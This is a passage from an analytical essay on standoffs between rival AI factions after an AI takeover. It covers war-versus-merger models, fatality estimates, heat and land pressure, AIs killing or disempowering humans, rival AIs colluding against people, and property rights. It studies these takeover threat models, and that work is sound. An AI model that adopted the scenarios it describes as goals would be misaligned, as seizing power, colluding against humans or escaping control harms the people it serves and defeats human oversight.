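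The calculation for decisions assumes that each decision carries a new risk, which may be wrong. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question does not become more dangerous by answering it a million times. Its risk comes from new situations, and the physical world may limit how often these arise. Today's language models are less consistent. Jensen and colleagues got varying answers when they repeated the same questions about escalation. A faction whose answers varied in this way would run a small risk of choosing to attack each time it considered the question.

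Speed also affects patience. If a faction discounts the future by 1% per subjective year, output one calendar year from now is worth only about 0.004% as much to it as output today. It would treat war damage that took a calendar year to repair as practically permanent. In the earlier example of two equal factions, it would accept arms spending of almost 15% of total output rather than fight, compared with 0.15% if it discounted by 1% per calendar year. Fast factions might therefore be easier to deter, if their patience depends on subjective time and rebuilding does not speed up with their thinking.

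### Ending in merger instead of war

A standoff can also end in merger, which changes the argument about inevitability. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a war that ends the standoff and a 1.5% chance of a merger. The total is 2%, so the standoff lasts 50 years on average, and a quarter of such standoffs end in war. In general, if the yearly rates are *w* for war and *m* for merger, the average duration is 1/(*w* + *m*) and the share that end in war is

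*w*/(*w* + *m*).

If merger were impossible, the same 0.5% annual chance of war would lead to war in 39% of cases within a century, and in every case eventually. When merger is possible, about 22% of standoffs end in war within a century, 65% end in merger and 13% are still going. The chance of war in any given year is the same, but merger often ends the standoff before a war starts, so a short standoff may be a sign of success.

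Thinking faster would not necessarily change the share of standoffs that end in war. If it made both war and merger a thousand times as frequent, the average standoff would last 18 days instead of 50 years, but a quarter would still end in war. If it sped up only negotiations, nearly all would end in merger.

The outcome also depends on when merger becomes possible. If the factions could fight but not merge for the first 50 years, and the rates after that were the same as before, the share ending in war would rise from 25% to about 42%.

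Attempts to merge can cause wars, since one side may cheat or panic during the handover. Suppose the factions have a 2% chance of attempting a merger each year, and a quarter of these attempts lead to war. Together with the 0.5% risk from other causes, the yearly chance of war is 1%, and the yearly chance of a successful merger is 1.5%. Such standoffs last 40 years on average, and 40% of them end in war.

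Attempts to merge are still worth making if the only alternative is a constant annual risk of 0.5%, because that eventually makes war certain. They make less sense if the factions expect the risk to fall quickly without a merger. If the risk starts at 0.5% and falls by 2% a year, the chance that war ever breaks out is only about 22%. Factions in that position would do better to wait until they could merge more safely.

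## Whether humans would stay alive

AI factions could deter each other for decades and wipe out humanity in the meantime. They could also leave people alone during the standoff and then kill them in the war that ends it. These are separate risks, and lowering one can raise the other. For example, a rapid arms build-up might prevent war for a long time while ruining the climate that people need.

### Estimates for an AI takeover

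The most detailed estimates of how many people would die concern AI takeover in general. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He guesses that about 50% of people now alive would die, on average, and that humans would go extinct in about 25% of cases. He counts only extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, and he treats anyone who agrees to live on as a computer simulation of their own brain as alive. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

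| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter humans | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

An AI that cared nothing for humans would probably kill them as a by-product of its industry, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern for humans could be enough to keep them alive. He puts the chance of such concern at about 85%, and the chance that something stops the AI from acting on it at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that such concern exists and keeps humans alive.

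A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but still choose one more galaxy over keeping humans alive. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up a small amount of resources to keep humans alive, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of preference a powerful AI would have.

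In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover. He thinks an intermediate death toll is unlikely, because people would fight back if they saw the oceans heating up, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they collapse. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share.

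The 89% figure depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% seems to exclude every case in which fewer than 1% die. If a tenth of those cases also counted as takeovers, the figure would fall to about 76%.

Neither forecast is specifically about a standoff. Some of the deaths would come before one began, while the AIs were taking power from humans. The estimate for industrial growth needs the most adjustment, because Greenblatt says slight concern for humans may not be enough if several AIs are competing in an industrial race and cannot coordinate.

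### Land, energy and heat

A single dominant AI can wait a month and lose almost nothing, since nobody will take its place in the meantime. Waiting is riskier for a faction in a standoff. If capabilities are doubling every month, a month's pause leaves its rival twice as capable. A faction might care enough about humans to give up a billionth of its resources for them, but not enough to risk its own survival.

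The pressure to take resources from humans is greatest when rival AI factions are short of land and power. Fields that feed people could hold solar panels, and rivers that supply cities could cool data centres. Even a faction that did not want to grow quickly would have to do so or fight once its rival started growing quickly.

Heat could kill people even if nobody took their land. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If the factions started from today's total and doubled it every year, using nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, it would take a little over nine years for their waste heat to equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the surface by about 7°C, according to a simple calculation that ignores melting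 ice and other feedbacks. At a growth rate of 3% a year, reaching that level of waste heat would take more than two centuries.

Pollution works similarly. Each faction gets all the benefit of its own dirty factories but suffers only part of the damage, and machines can tolerate air and water that would kill people. As long as a faction depends on human workers, it has to keep at least those workers fed and healthy. Once it no longer needs them, its only reason to limit pollution is the harm to its own equipment, unless it cares about people for their own sake.

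The factions could agree to slow down together so that neither fell behind. A limit on total heat would be easier to police than most arms-control limits, because satellites can measure the temperature of a power station or an ocean far more easily than inspectors can find a hidden missile. A faction confident in its ability to retaliate could also let its rival get somewhat ahead. A secure standoff with limits on growth might therefore be almost as safe for humans, in this respect, as a single AI with slight concern for them, though an insecure standoff would be much more dangerous.

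### Killing humans for security

People could sabotage an AI faction, build a new AI to compete with it, or help its rival. A single dominant AI might regard such people as only a nuisance, but a faction in a standoff might be most endangered by what they know. Its ability to retaliate may depend on hidden weapons, and anyone living near a hidden site could reveal the location to the rival.

Killing humans would also be risky for an AI faction. Hunting down billions of people would tie up robots and weapons that the faction needs to guard against its rival, and the rival might mistake the operation for the start of an attack. If the faction would gain 1 from getting rid of humans and lose 100 from a war with its rival, a 1% chance of causing that war by mistake would cancel the gain.

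These obstacles are weaker than they look. A faction could attack humans with an engineered disease, which would require few of its forces. The factions could also warn each other before acting, as states do before missile tests. Better communication makes accidental war less likely, but it would also let a faction attack humans with less risk of alarming its rival.

Human labour gives people some protection at first. Data centres, power stations and chip factories currently need people to build and repair them, so an attack on the workers would damage the faction that employs them. But a few million skilled workers might be enough, which would leave the other eight billion people with little protection. Workers can also become targets. If a faction cannot run its power stations without human engineers, a rival can cripple it by killing them, and could do so with a disease that would not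 harm machines.

Once robots can do the work, B no longer has that reason to attack A's engineers, but A has no reason to protect them either, and a rival might not see an attack on them as an attack on A. Nobody knows how long this transition would take. If a standoff began before it was complete, both factions would have a strong incentive to finish automating quickly, because a faction that depends on people is easier to disrupt.

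### Fighting below the level of all-out war

Deterrence might stop the factions from attacking each other's arsenals but still leave them free to fight over less important things. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea, the **stability-instability paradox**, in the 1960s. If both sides are confident that neither will let a conflict escalate to nuclear war, each has less to fear from starting a small conflict.

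The usual example is the Cold War. The nuclear balance between the superpowers was stable, but they supported opposing sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, and millions of people died.

Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons generally have this effect. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found more disputes and wars between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely but smaller conflicts were more common, as the paradox predicts. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found no significant difference between pairs of nuclear states and other pairs, in wars or in smaller conflicts. *Ignore the Paradox* (Bailo and Goldsmith) calls the evidence "at best equivocal" and very flimsy.

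*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compares pairs of nuclear-armed states whose balance is stable with pairs whose balance is unstable, which is more relevant here than comparing nuclear states with others. A move from instability to stability is associated with a 950% increase in the chance of a militarised dispute, so a yearly chance of 2%, for instance, would become 21%. Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

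This could be true even if Bell and Miller are right, because stable and unstable pairs can differ greatly while their combined average is similar to that of other states. But there have been few pairs of nuclear rivals, and most disputes kill few people or none. The finding is a reason to expect more clashes in a secure standoff, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people would die in them.

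AI factions would probably fight in places that neither side needs for its survival. While they depend on human workers, some cities are too valuable to one side for the other to attack safely. Once they stop needing workers, most cities could become battlegrounds, as Korea and Angola did during the Cold War. People would still live on the land the machines were fighting over, even if they no longer served as soldiers.

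Limited fighting could also kill people indirectly. If one faction shut down its rival's power grid for a month, the rival might run its essential computers on backup power while the people nearby lost clean water, refrigerated food and hospital care. The factions might consider this a minor incident. Repeated clashes like this could kill a large share of humanity, though they seem less likely than uncontrolled industrial growth to kill everyone.

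### Whether rivals would protect humans

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that humans would be safer with several competing AIs than with one. If a single AI rules the world, human survival depends entirely on what it wants. If one of several AIs tries to exterminate humanity, a rival that expects to lose by it may resist. An AI may also be too busy with its rivals to bother with people, who could use the time to recover some strength.

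Wu argues that even an AI that tries to help might misunderstand what people mean by happiness and decide to drug everyone. An AI that ruled alone could impose this mistake on the whole world, but rival AIs might limit or reverse it. Wu therefore prefers competition whether the AIs are kind, hostile or a mixture of the two.

The argument assumes that no AI can destroy or control another, and that this lasts for a significant time. A secure standoff roughly fits this assumption, since the factions may be able to hurt each other badly but not win. Wu's comparison therefore applies mainly while the standoff holds. It doesn't cover a war that ends the standoff, which a single ruler would have no rival to fight.

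Rivalry also gives a faction less reason to protect people than Wu suggests. If A begins to turn farmland into factories, B could threaten war to stop it, or it could turn other farmland into factories of its own. The second response lets B keep up with A without risking war. B has a reason to protect people only if it values them, needs them, or would lose more than A if they died.

More factions also mean more chances that one of them will want to kill people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubts that the number of AIs matters much compared with the power of the leading one. Greenblatt replies that if many rogue AIs are in different situations, mass killing is more likely to benefit at least one of them.

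Whether Wu or Greenblatt is right depends on how easily rivals can stop an attack on humans. Suppose each faction has an independent 5% chance of trying to exterminate humanity, and each of its rivals has the same independent chance of stopping the attempt.

| Number of factions | Each rival stops 10% of attempts | Each rival stops 50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 4.9% |
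| 5 | 15% | 1.6% |

The figures are the chances that an attempt succeeds. With two factions, each must stop about half of the other's attempts just to make humans as safe as they would be under one AI. That might be possible against an army of robots, which a rival could see and attack. It seems much harder against a disease that spreads before anyone notices, unless the rival cares enough about people to prepare vaccines.

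### The comparison with other species

A more hopeful argument draws on nature, where species with conflicting needs often live alongside each other. Some benefit from each other. Ethiopian wolves, for example, leave young gelada monkeys alone, perhaps because the wolves catch rodents more easily among the herd. Others avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish. Most ignore each other, as people ignore most plankton. On this view, an AI with strange goals is more likely to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them than to wipe them out.

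Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily change this. A technology that makes it easier to kill every jellyfish may also make it easier to keep them away from swimmers, and the choice depends on which takes fewer resources. Even on this argument, indifference can be deadly. For example, people have harmed rainforest species without particularly wanting to.

The argument's main weakness is how it counts cases. Most pairs of species coexist because they want different things or never meet, so they are weak evidence about what happens to a species living on land that a much stronger one wants. People who cleared forests for farms did not want to kill the animals there, but many of the animals died anyway. To keep out of people's way, a faction would also have to leave them land, and it would give up more by doing so as it found better uses for that land.

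An arms race makes it even harder for the factions to spare resources for humans. A farmer with plenty of land may leave a corner of it wild, but may not if producing less means losing the farm to a neighbour. The wolves and monkeys are a better comparison for the early part of a standoff, when the factions still get something from humans. Similarly, people have good reason to keep bees alive because they pollinate crops, but that reason would be weaker if a machine could do it more cheaply.

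### How the standoff ends

**War** is probably the most dangerous outcome for people. The factions would attack power stations, factories and communications, many of which people need too. A faction fighting for its survival would have little reason to spare land or energy for humans, and if its rival valued human lives, it might threaten people to make the rival surrender. Nuclear or biological weapons could kill billions. But a war that wrecked the factions' robots might make human labour valuable again, which would give the surviving factions a reason to keep people alive.

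**Conquest with little fighting** could leave cities almost untouched. For instance, one faction might take over its rival's computers through a software flaw before any missiles were launched. Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and expects this to apply to AI to some extent. Several commenters reply that the leaders of a coup need people to govern and countries to trade with, while an AI may need neither.

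That objection is less serious when the target is another AI, because the conqueror is trying to seize or disable machines, and killing people would not necessarily help. The larger danger comes afterwards, when no rival is left to object to what the winner does. But the industrial race is also over by then, so the winner can slow down for people's sake without falling behind, if it cares about them even slightly. The survivors then depend on the goals of one AI, which makes Greenblatt's 70% estimate for slight concern more relevant than it was during the race.

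**Merger** also ends the race, and it may preserve a concern for humans that only one faction had. Suppose each faction has an independent 70% chance of caring enough to keep people alive. If one conquers the other, the chance that the winner cares is 70%. If they merge into a successor that serves both sides' goals, the chance that at least one side cared is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A faction that didn't care would have no strong reason to object to keeping people alive, since doing so takes so few resources.

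But a merger can preserve hostility in the same way. If each faction had an independent 8% chance of actively wanting people dead, the chance that at least one did would be about 15%. The successor might then have to weigh one side's wish to save humans against the other's wish to kill them. Two factions trained by similar methods would probably have similar attitudes, so a merger would add less protection than the 91% suggests. A merger still looks like the safest of these endings for people, provided the handover does not start a war.

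### Adding the risks together

A short calculation can combine the danger during a standoff with the danger at its end. All the numbers are illustrations. Let *h* be the yearly chance that humans go extinct while the standoff holds, *e* the yearly chance that the standoff ends, and *k* the chance that its ending wipes them out. If the yearly chances are small and constant, humans survive both the standoff and its end with probability

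(1 − *k*) × *e*/(*e* + *h*).

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a quarter of standoffs end in war and the rest end in merger or in conquest with little fighting. If war would wipe out humanity 60% of the time and the other endings 20% of the time, then *k*, the chance that the ending wipes out humanity, is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30%. The table compares a standoff that would last 50 years on average with one that would last 500. It assumes that people who survive the ending face no further risk.

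| Yearly extinction risk | Average length of standoff | Humans alive after a century | Humans survive the standoff and its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 years | 71% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 86% | 47% |
| 1% | 50 years | 49% | 47% |
| 1% | 500 years | 38% | 12% |

If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the longer standoff is better for people alive today and their children because it postpones a dangerous ending. But it is worse for humanity in the long run, because people have to survive both the extra centuries and the ending. If the yearly risk is 1%, the longer standoff is worse even over the first century.

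Extra time could help if the factions used it to make the ending safer. But at a yearly risk of 0.1%, the 500-year standoff would give humans a 61% chance of survival even if its ending were completely safe, compared with 67% for the 50-year standoff with a 30% risk at its end.

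## Whether humans would keep any influence

Humans could survive a standoff and still have no say in what the factions do. In this scenario no government can command an AI faction or switch it off, so people would have influence only if a faction wanted something from them or feared something they could do. Human help might be worth more to two evenly matched rivals than to a single AI that ruled everything.

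### Tipping an even contest

The basic argument for humans keeping some influence is that they might be unable to defeat or control either of two superintelligent AIs, but if the two fought each other, human support could decide which one won. A reader makes this argument in a comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technology research.

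Suppose AI system A has 48% of total strength, its rival B has 47% and humans have 5%, and the stronger side always wins. With human help, A wins by 53 to 47 or B wins by 52 to 48, so both have reason to seek it. If the split is 60 to 35 instead, A beats B and the humans together by 60 to 40, and human support is worth nothing to either. Humans can decide the contest only if the gap between A and B is smaller than their own share. If A's share were equally likely to be anything from 35% to 60%, they could do so a fifth of the time.

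Real wars are less predictable, which makes the cut-off less sharp. Suppose luck and hidden weapons add a random error to the gap, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the 48/47 case, A then has about a 73% chance of winning if humans help A and a 34% chance if they help B. In the 60/35 case, switching human help from A to B lowers A's chance only from 99.9% to 98%.

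Humans would also have to act together. If people worth 3 points sided with A and people worth 2 points sided with B, their net effect would be one point in A's favor. Each faction would have a reason to divide them, and might find it cheaper to win human support with propaganda than to pay for it.

If both factions have a secure second strike, an extra 5% from human support matters much less, because the weaker side can still ruin the stronger one. Human support is therefore most valuable when the standoff is fragile, which is also when war is most likely.

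Humans would also have trouble enforcing a deal. If A promised them a tenth of everything for helping it defeat B, nobody could make A keep its promise once B was defeated. Humans would do better to keep the contest undecided, as Britain long tried to do in Europe by opposing whichever continental power was strongest. They could promise to join whichever faction was attacked, so that in the 48/47 case any attacker would expect to lose. But a war between AIs might be over before human leaders met to discuss it. To keep their promise, humans might have to leave the decision to an AI of their own, which might not stay loyal.

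### How long humans could hold 5%

The table shows how a 5% human share would shrink if human strength grew by 3% a year, a good rate for a human economy, and the factions grew faster.

| Factions' yearly growth | Human share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.007% |

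If the factions doubled in strength every year and stayed one point apart, after five years the human choice of side would change A's chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points, down from 38 at the start. If they doubled every month, the human share would fall to about 0.001% within a year. People would then be able to tip the balance for only months, and would have to use that power quickly to obtain something more durable.

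Humans could hold their share for longer by growing faster. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* discusses brain-computer interfaces, digital copies of human brains, and personal AIs that negotiate for their owners, though it calls the brain technologies possibly the most speculative of its proposals. Humans could also hold their share for longer if the factions grew more slowly. The factions might agree to this for their own safety, and humans would benefit without taking part in the agreement.

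### Whether rivals would make a deal at human expense

A party that can tip the balance is also a tempting target. If A seizes everything humans hold, it leads B by 53 to 47, so B cannot ignore the threat. B could defend the humans, seize their property first, or propose splitting it equally, which would leave the factions at 50.5 and 49.5. An equal split preserves the balance and removes a party that might upset it. It also requires much less trust than a merger, because each faction can take a little at a time, watch the other do the same, and keep all its weapons.

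In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis explains why rival AIs might ally against humans even if they hate each other. In the post's main example, two hostile industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in return for protection. One nation takes the offer seriously, but it meets its enemy far more often than it meets the tribe, and it hints at the offer to its enemy to gain an advantage in another dispute. The enemy works out what the tribe is planning and makes a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe together. They succeed because they get many more chances to improve their deal than the tribe gets to improve its own.

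The difference in speed would be much greater between AIs and people. If two AI factions could exchange an offer every second and human leaders needed a day to reply, the factions could exchange 86,400 offers before the leaders answered.

A commenter on the post objects that colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other, while the peoples they met chose sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thinks their choice of allies probably mattered. The commenter also expects AIs that partly share human values to form an alliance around those values. Ruthenis concedes that this argument is stronger than the one the post argues against, but asks how often colonised peoples gained by playing both sides.

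Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that if AIs' goals differ from humans' goals and the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. He is replying to people who expect a balance of power among many AIs to stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would already equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. In the example above, AIs hold 95% and humans 5%, and it makes no difference to humans how evenly A and B divide the 95%.

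Karnofsky's reply depends on the AIs' willingness to coordinate. In a later comment, he says it is unclear whether AIs would find it easier to work with each other than with humans, though he considers it reasonably likely if they were all built with similar methods. Rivals might not need to cooperate closely, since each could take the human land nearest to it and leave the rest to the other.

### Colonies, buffer states and neutral countries

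European empires fought each other for centuries and still divided other peoples' land among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African state taking part. They remained rivals, and most of them were at war with each other 30 years later. A commenter on LessWrong imagines someone in a Native American tribe making the disastrously wrong prediction that the laws and balance of power that kept peace among Europeans would also protect the tribe if it signed treaties like any other nation.

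The Iroquois Confederacy did better, keeping considerable freedom for decades by balancing between Britain and France. After France gave up Canada in 1763, Britain had much less reason to seek Iroquois goodwill. Humans who had relied on their ability to tip the balance between rival AI systems would similarly lose that power, and be badly placed, if one system conquered the others or the systems merged.

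Being between two rivals can be dangerous even while the rivalry lasts. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied how states since 1816 had lost control of their foreign policy to other states. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more likely to die in this way than other states. Both rivals might be content to leave the buffer alone, but neither can trust the other to do so, so each has a reason to take it first. Rivals can also split the buffer evenly. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland out of existence between 1772 and 1795, partly to stop any one of them from gaining too much.

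Some states in this position have kept their independence. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and survived, though it gave up territory to both empires. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars. In 1955 the Soviet Union and the Western powers agreed to withdraw their troops from Austria, which then declared itself neutral. Finland kept its own elected government throughout the Cold War but deferred to Moscow in much of its foreign policy.

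These countries survived partly because the fighting or the risk of a wider war would have outweighed what a rival gained by taking them. Humans would have the best chance of a similar arrangement if they lived on land that neither faction needed much and both could easily watch. But they would lose this protection if a faction found a use for the land. Fazal also found that violent takeovers became much rarer after 1945, which she attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. AI factions would have no such norm unless they created one.

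### What humans could threaten or offer

A secure arsenal would give humans some influence even if the factions were not evenly matched. Suppose that taking everything humans hold would add 5 to a faction's strength, and that human retaliation would subtract 20. The faction would then lose strength on average by attacking if retaliation were more than 25% likely.

Rivalry among AIs increases the effect of any damage humans do. A faction that leads by 48 to 47 falls behind if it loses only 2 points, while a single ruling AI could absorb the same loss and rebuild. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, points out that insurgents often do serious harm to much stronger opponents. The host, Daniel Filan, adds that humans would have more to destroy as the AIs' property became more valuable, although the AIs might also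 be much better at protecting it.

Such an arsenal would be hard to get and keep. Factions that had escaped human control would have had good reason to seize or disable human nuclear weapons early on. Any weapons left would depend on crews that a faction might deceive and communications it might compromise. The threat would also weaken as the factions moved their hardware underground or into space, and hidden weapons would give both factions a reason to search human territory.

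People who run power stations or chip factories could make the less violent threat of refusing to work, which could cause one faction to fall behind the other. This threat works only until machines can do their jobs.

Humans might also serve as a neutral party. A faction could be more willing to admit human inspectors than a third AI, since humans would be too weak to exploit most of what they saw. After the Korean War, the two sides accepted inspectors from Switzerland, Sweden, Poland and Czechoslovakia to monitor the armistice. The inspections ended in 1956 amid accusations of violations. Human inspectors of AI factions would depend just as much on both sides' goodwill. They could count missiles or confirm that a building was empty, but to check software they would need tools that neither faction had tampered with. If the factions learned to build sensors they both trusted, they would no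 longer need the inspectors.

### Rivals that inform on each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that the best protection against powerful AIs is other AIs. He writes that only accountability has ever restrained powerful people, and that it has worked best where elites compete as equals, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) rejects the three forms people usually expect AI to take: a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob and a single all-powerful system.

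His alternative is to encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity, tied to a "soul kernel" kept in one piece of hardware so that others could check who it was. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI without a registered identity. An AI that exposed another's misconduct would earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. Humans would not have to understand everything the AIs did, because rivals of equal intelligence would be watching them.

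Brin's scheme requires somebody who can give out the rewards and enforce the penalties. In a standoff, one AI faction could tell humans that another was planning to take their farmland, but humans could do little about it. The scheme therefore fits the period before AIs escape human control much better than the standoff itself. Opposing lawyers deal with each other more often than with their clients, yet they mostly serve those clients because the clients can dismiss them, which humans could not do to an AI faction. Brin writes, "I don't know that it will work," though he thinks nothing else can.

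People might still get some benefit from the rivalry between AI factions in a standoff. If human support were worth having, each faction would have a reason to reveal the other's plans, and people could compare the two accounts. They would learn more than under a single AI, even if both accounts were partly false.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* is hopeful for related reasons. It warns that a single centre of power could fix its own values permanently, attract ruthless people or fail all at once, and claims that institutions with several centres have historically been better for human flourishing. It accepts that a world with many powers would face constant takeover attempts and widely available weapons, and does not claim that such a world is necessarily better. The worlds it favours are networks of people, AIs and organisations that cooperate under shared rules, which have little in common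 with two armed rivals accountable to nobody.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) warns that AIs might check and balance each other while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. The citizens of ancient Athens similarly restrained each other through votes and courts but denied both to the people they enslaved.

### Whether factions would respect human property

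Humans might keep land, companies or money if the factions wanted their own property to be safe. The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein favour giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would harm both (Salib and Goldstein 2026). Assadi says their plan relies on AIs still wanting to hire people, but he thinks property rights could protect even humans who do no useful work.

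The other 49 US states could change the law or win a war to take Alaska's property, worth perhaps a trillion dollars, and share it out. Assadi argues that they don't because everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, Russian industrial output fell by about 80%. Assadi imagines AIs of three levels of ability. The weakest would hesitate to let the others rob humans, because newer AIs might one day make them obsolete too, and they would want to keep their savings.

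Filan doubts that the fear would extend so far, because the AIs could distinguish those who still do useful work from those who do not, and place only humans in the second group. Assadi replies that an AI expecting to become obsolete would not want that distinction to exist. Filan also points out that people do not spare pigs to set a good example for AI. Assadi thinks this is partly because most people have never considered the possibility, whereas every AI will know that better AIs may follow.

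In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to respect each other's property but take that of humans. They argue that this need not make an AI look like a thief to other AIs, just as people who see a farmer collecting a hen's eggs don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, so they would not have to judge each other's honesty by how they treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They think it is hard to say how or when the people living there would take over, but easy to predict that they would.

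The point about inspecting minds is weaker in a standoff, because factions that could reliably inspect each other's minds could probably merge. Rivals that can't do this have to judge each other by behaviour, and one that broke every promise to humans would look less trustworthy. But the egg example doesn't depend on reading minds. Two factions could easily adopt the rule that property belongs to those who can defend it, since each would already rely on its weapons for protection. Assadi's argument fits better if there are many factions of unequal strength, because the weakest have the most to fear from such a rule. He also assumes that humans and AIs start out in the same system of property, which may not be true of AIs that took power by force.

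The historical record on whether conquered groups keep any influence is mixed. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs until 1948, after British rule in India had ended. Conquerors often found it easier to govern through existing elites. The Cherokee, however, adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and the United States still took their land. Assadi considers this irrational, since it gave tribes further west every reason to fight to the death, but even if he is right, that did not protect the Cherokee. In the favourable cases, the conquerors also still needed local people to farm, pay taxes and keep order.

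### Losing influence without an attack

Human influence could also fade without an attack or a broken promise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did the work, people would lose most of their wages and therefore much of their power as consumers. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

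Humans could lose influence even if no AI seeks power. A company that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that does not. The winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people control a shrinking share of the economy, even if they are richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials.

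By the time a standoff began, humans would already have lost control of the most important decisions. They might still run towns, farms and businesses on a faction's territory, if the faction saw no reason to interfere. A single ruling AI could allow this indefinitely and lose little, but a faction with a rival would lose more. If letting humans veto new power stations and factories made faction A 2% weaker relative to its rival B each year, a lead of 48 to 47 would disappear in about a year, and after 35 years A would be only half as strong relative to B as it would have been.

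Rivalry between states has often given ordinary people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. States also had reason to provide schools and extend political rights, since they needed educated workers and motivated armies. A standoff could give people similar leverage while the factions needed them. Once machines could do the work, the same competition would push each faction to take back what it had granted.

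*Gradual Disempowerment* describes AIs shaping what people believe and want. Factions competing for human support would have a strong reason to do this. People might still be free to choose between them long after the factions had learned to control those choices.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A limited war or an agreed cap on growth could interrupt it. The factions could also agree to set aside equal amounts of land for humans to govern, so that neither fell behind the other, and check compliance by satellite. Without such an agreement, a standoff would probably slow the loss of human influence while the factions still needed human workers and speed it up afterwards.
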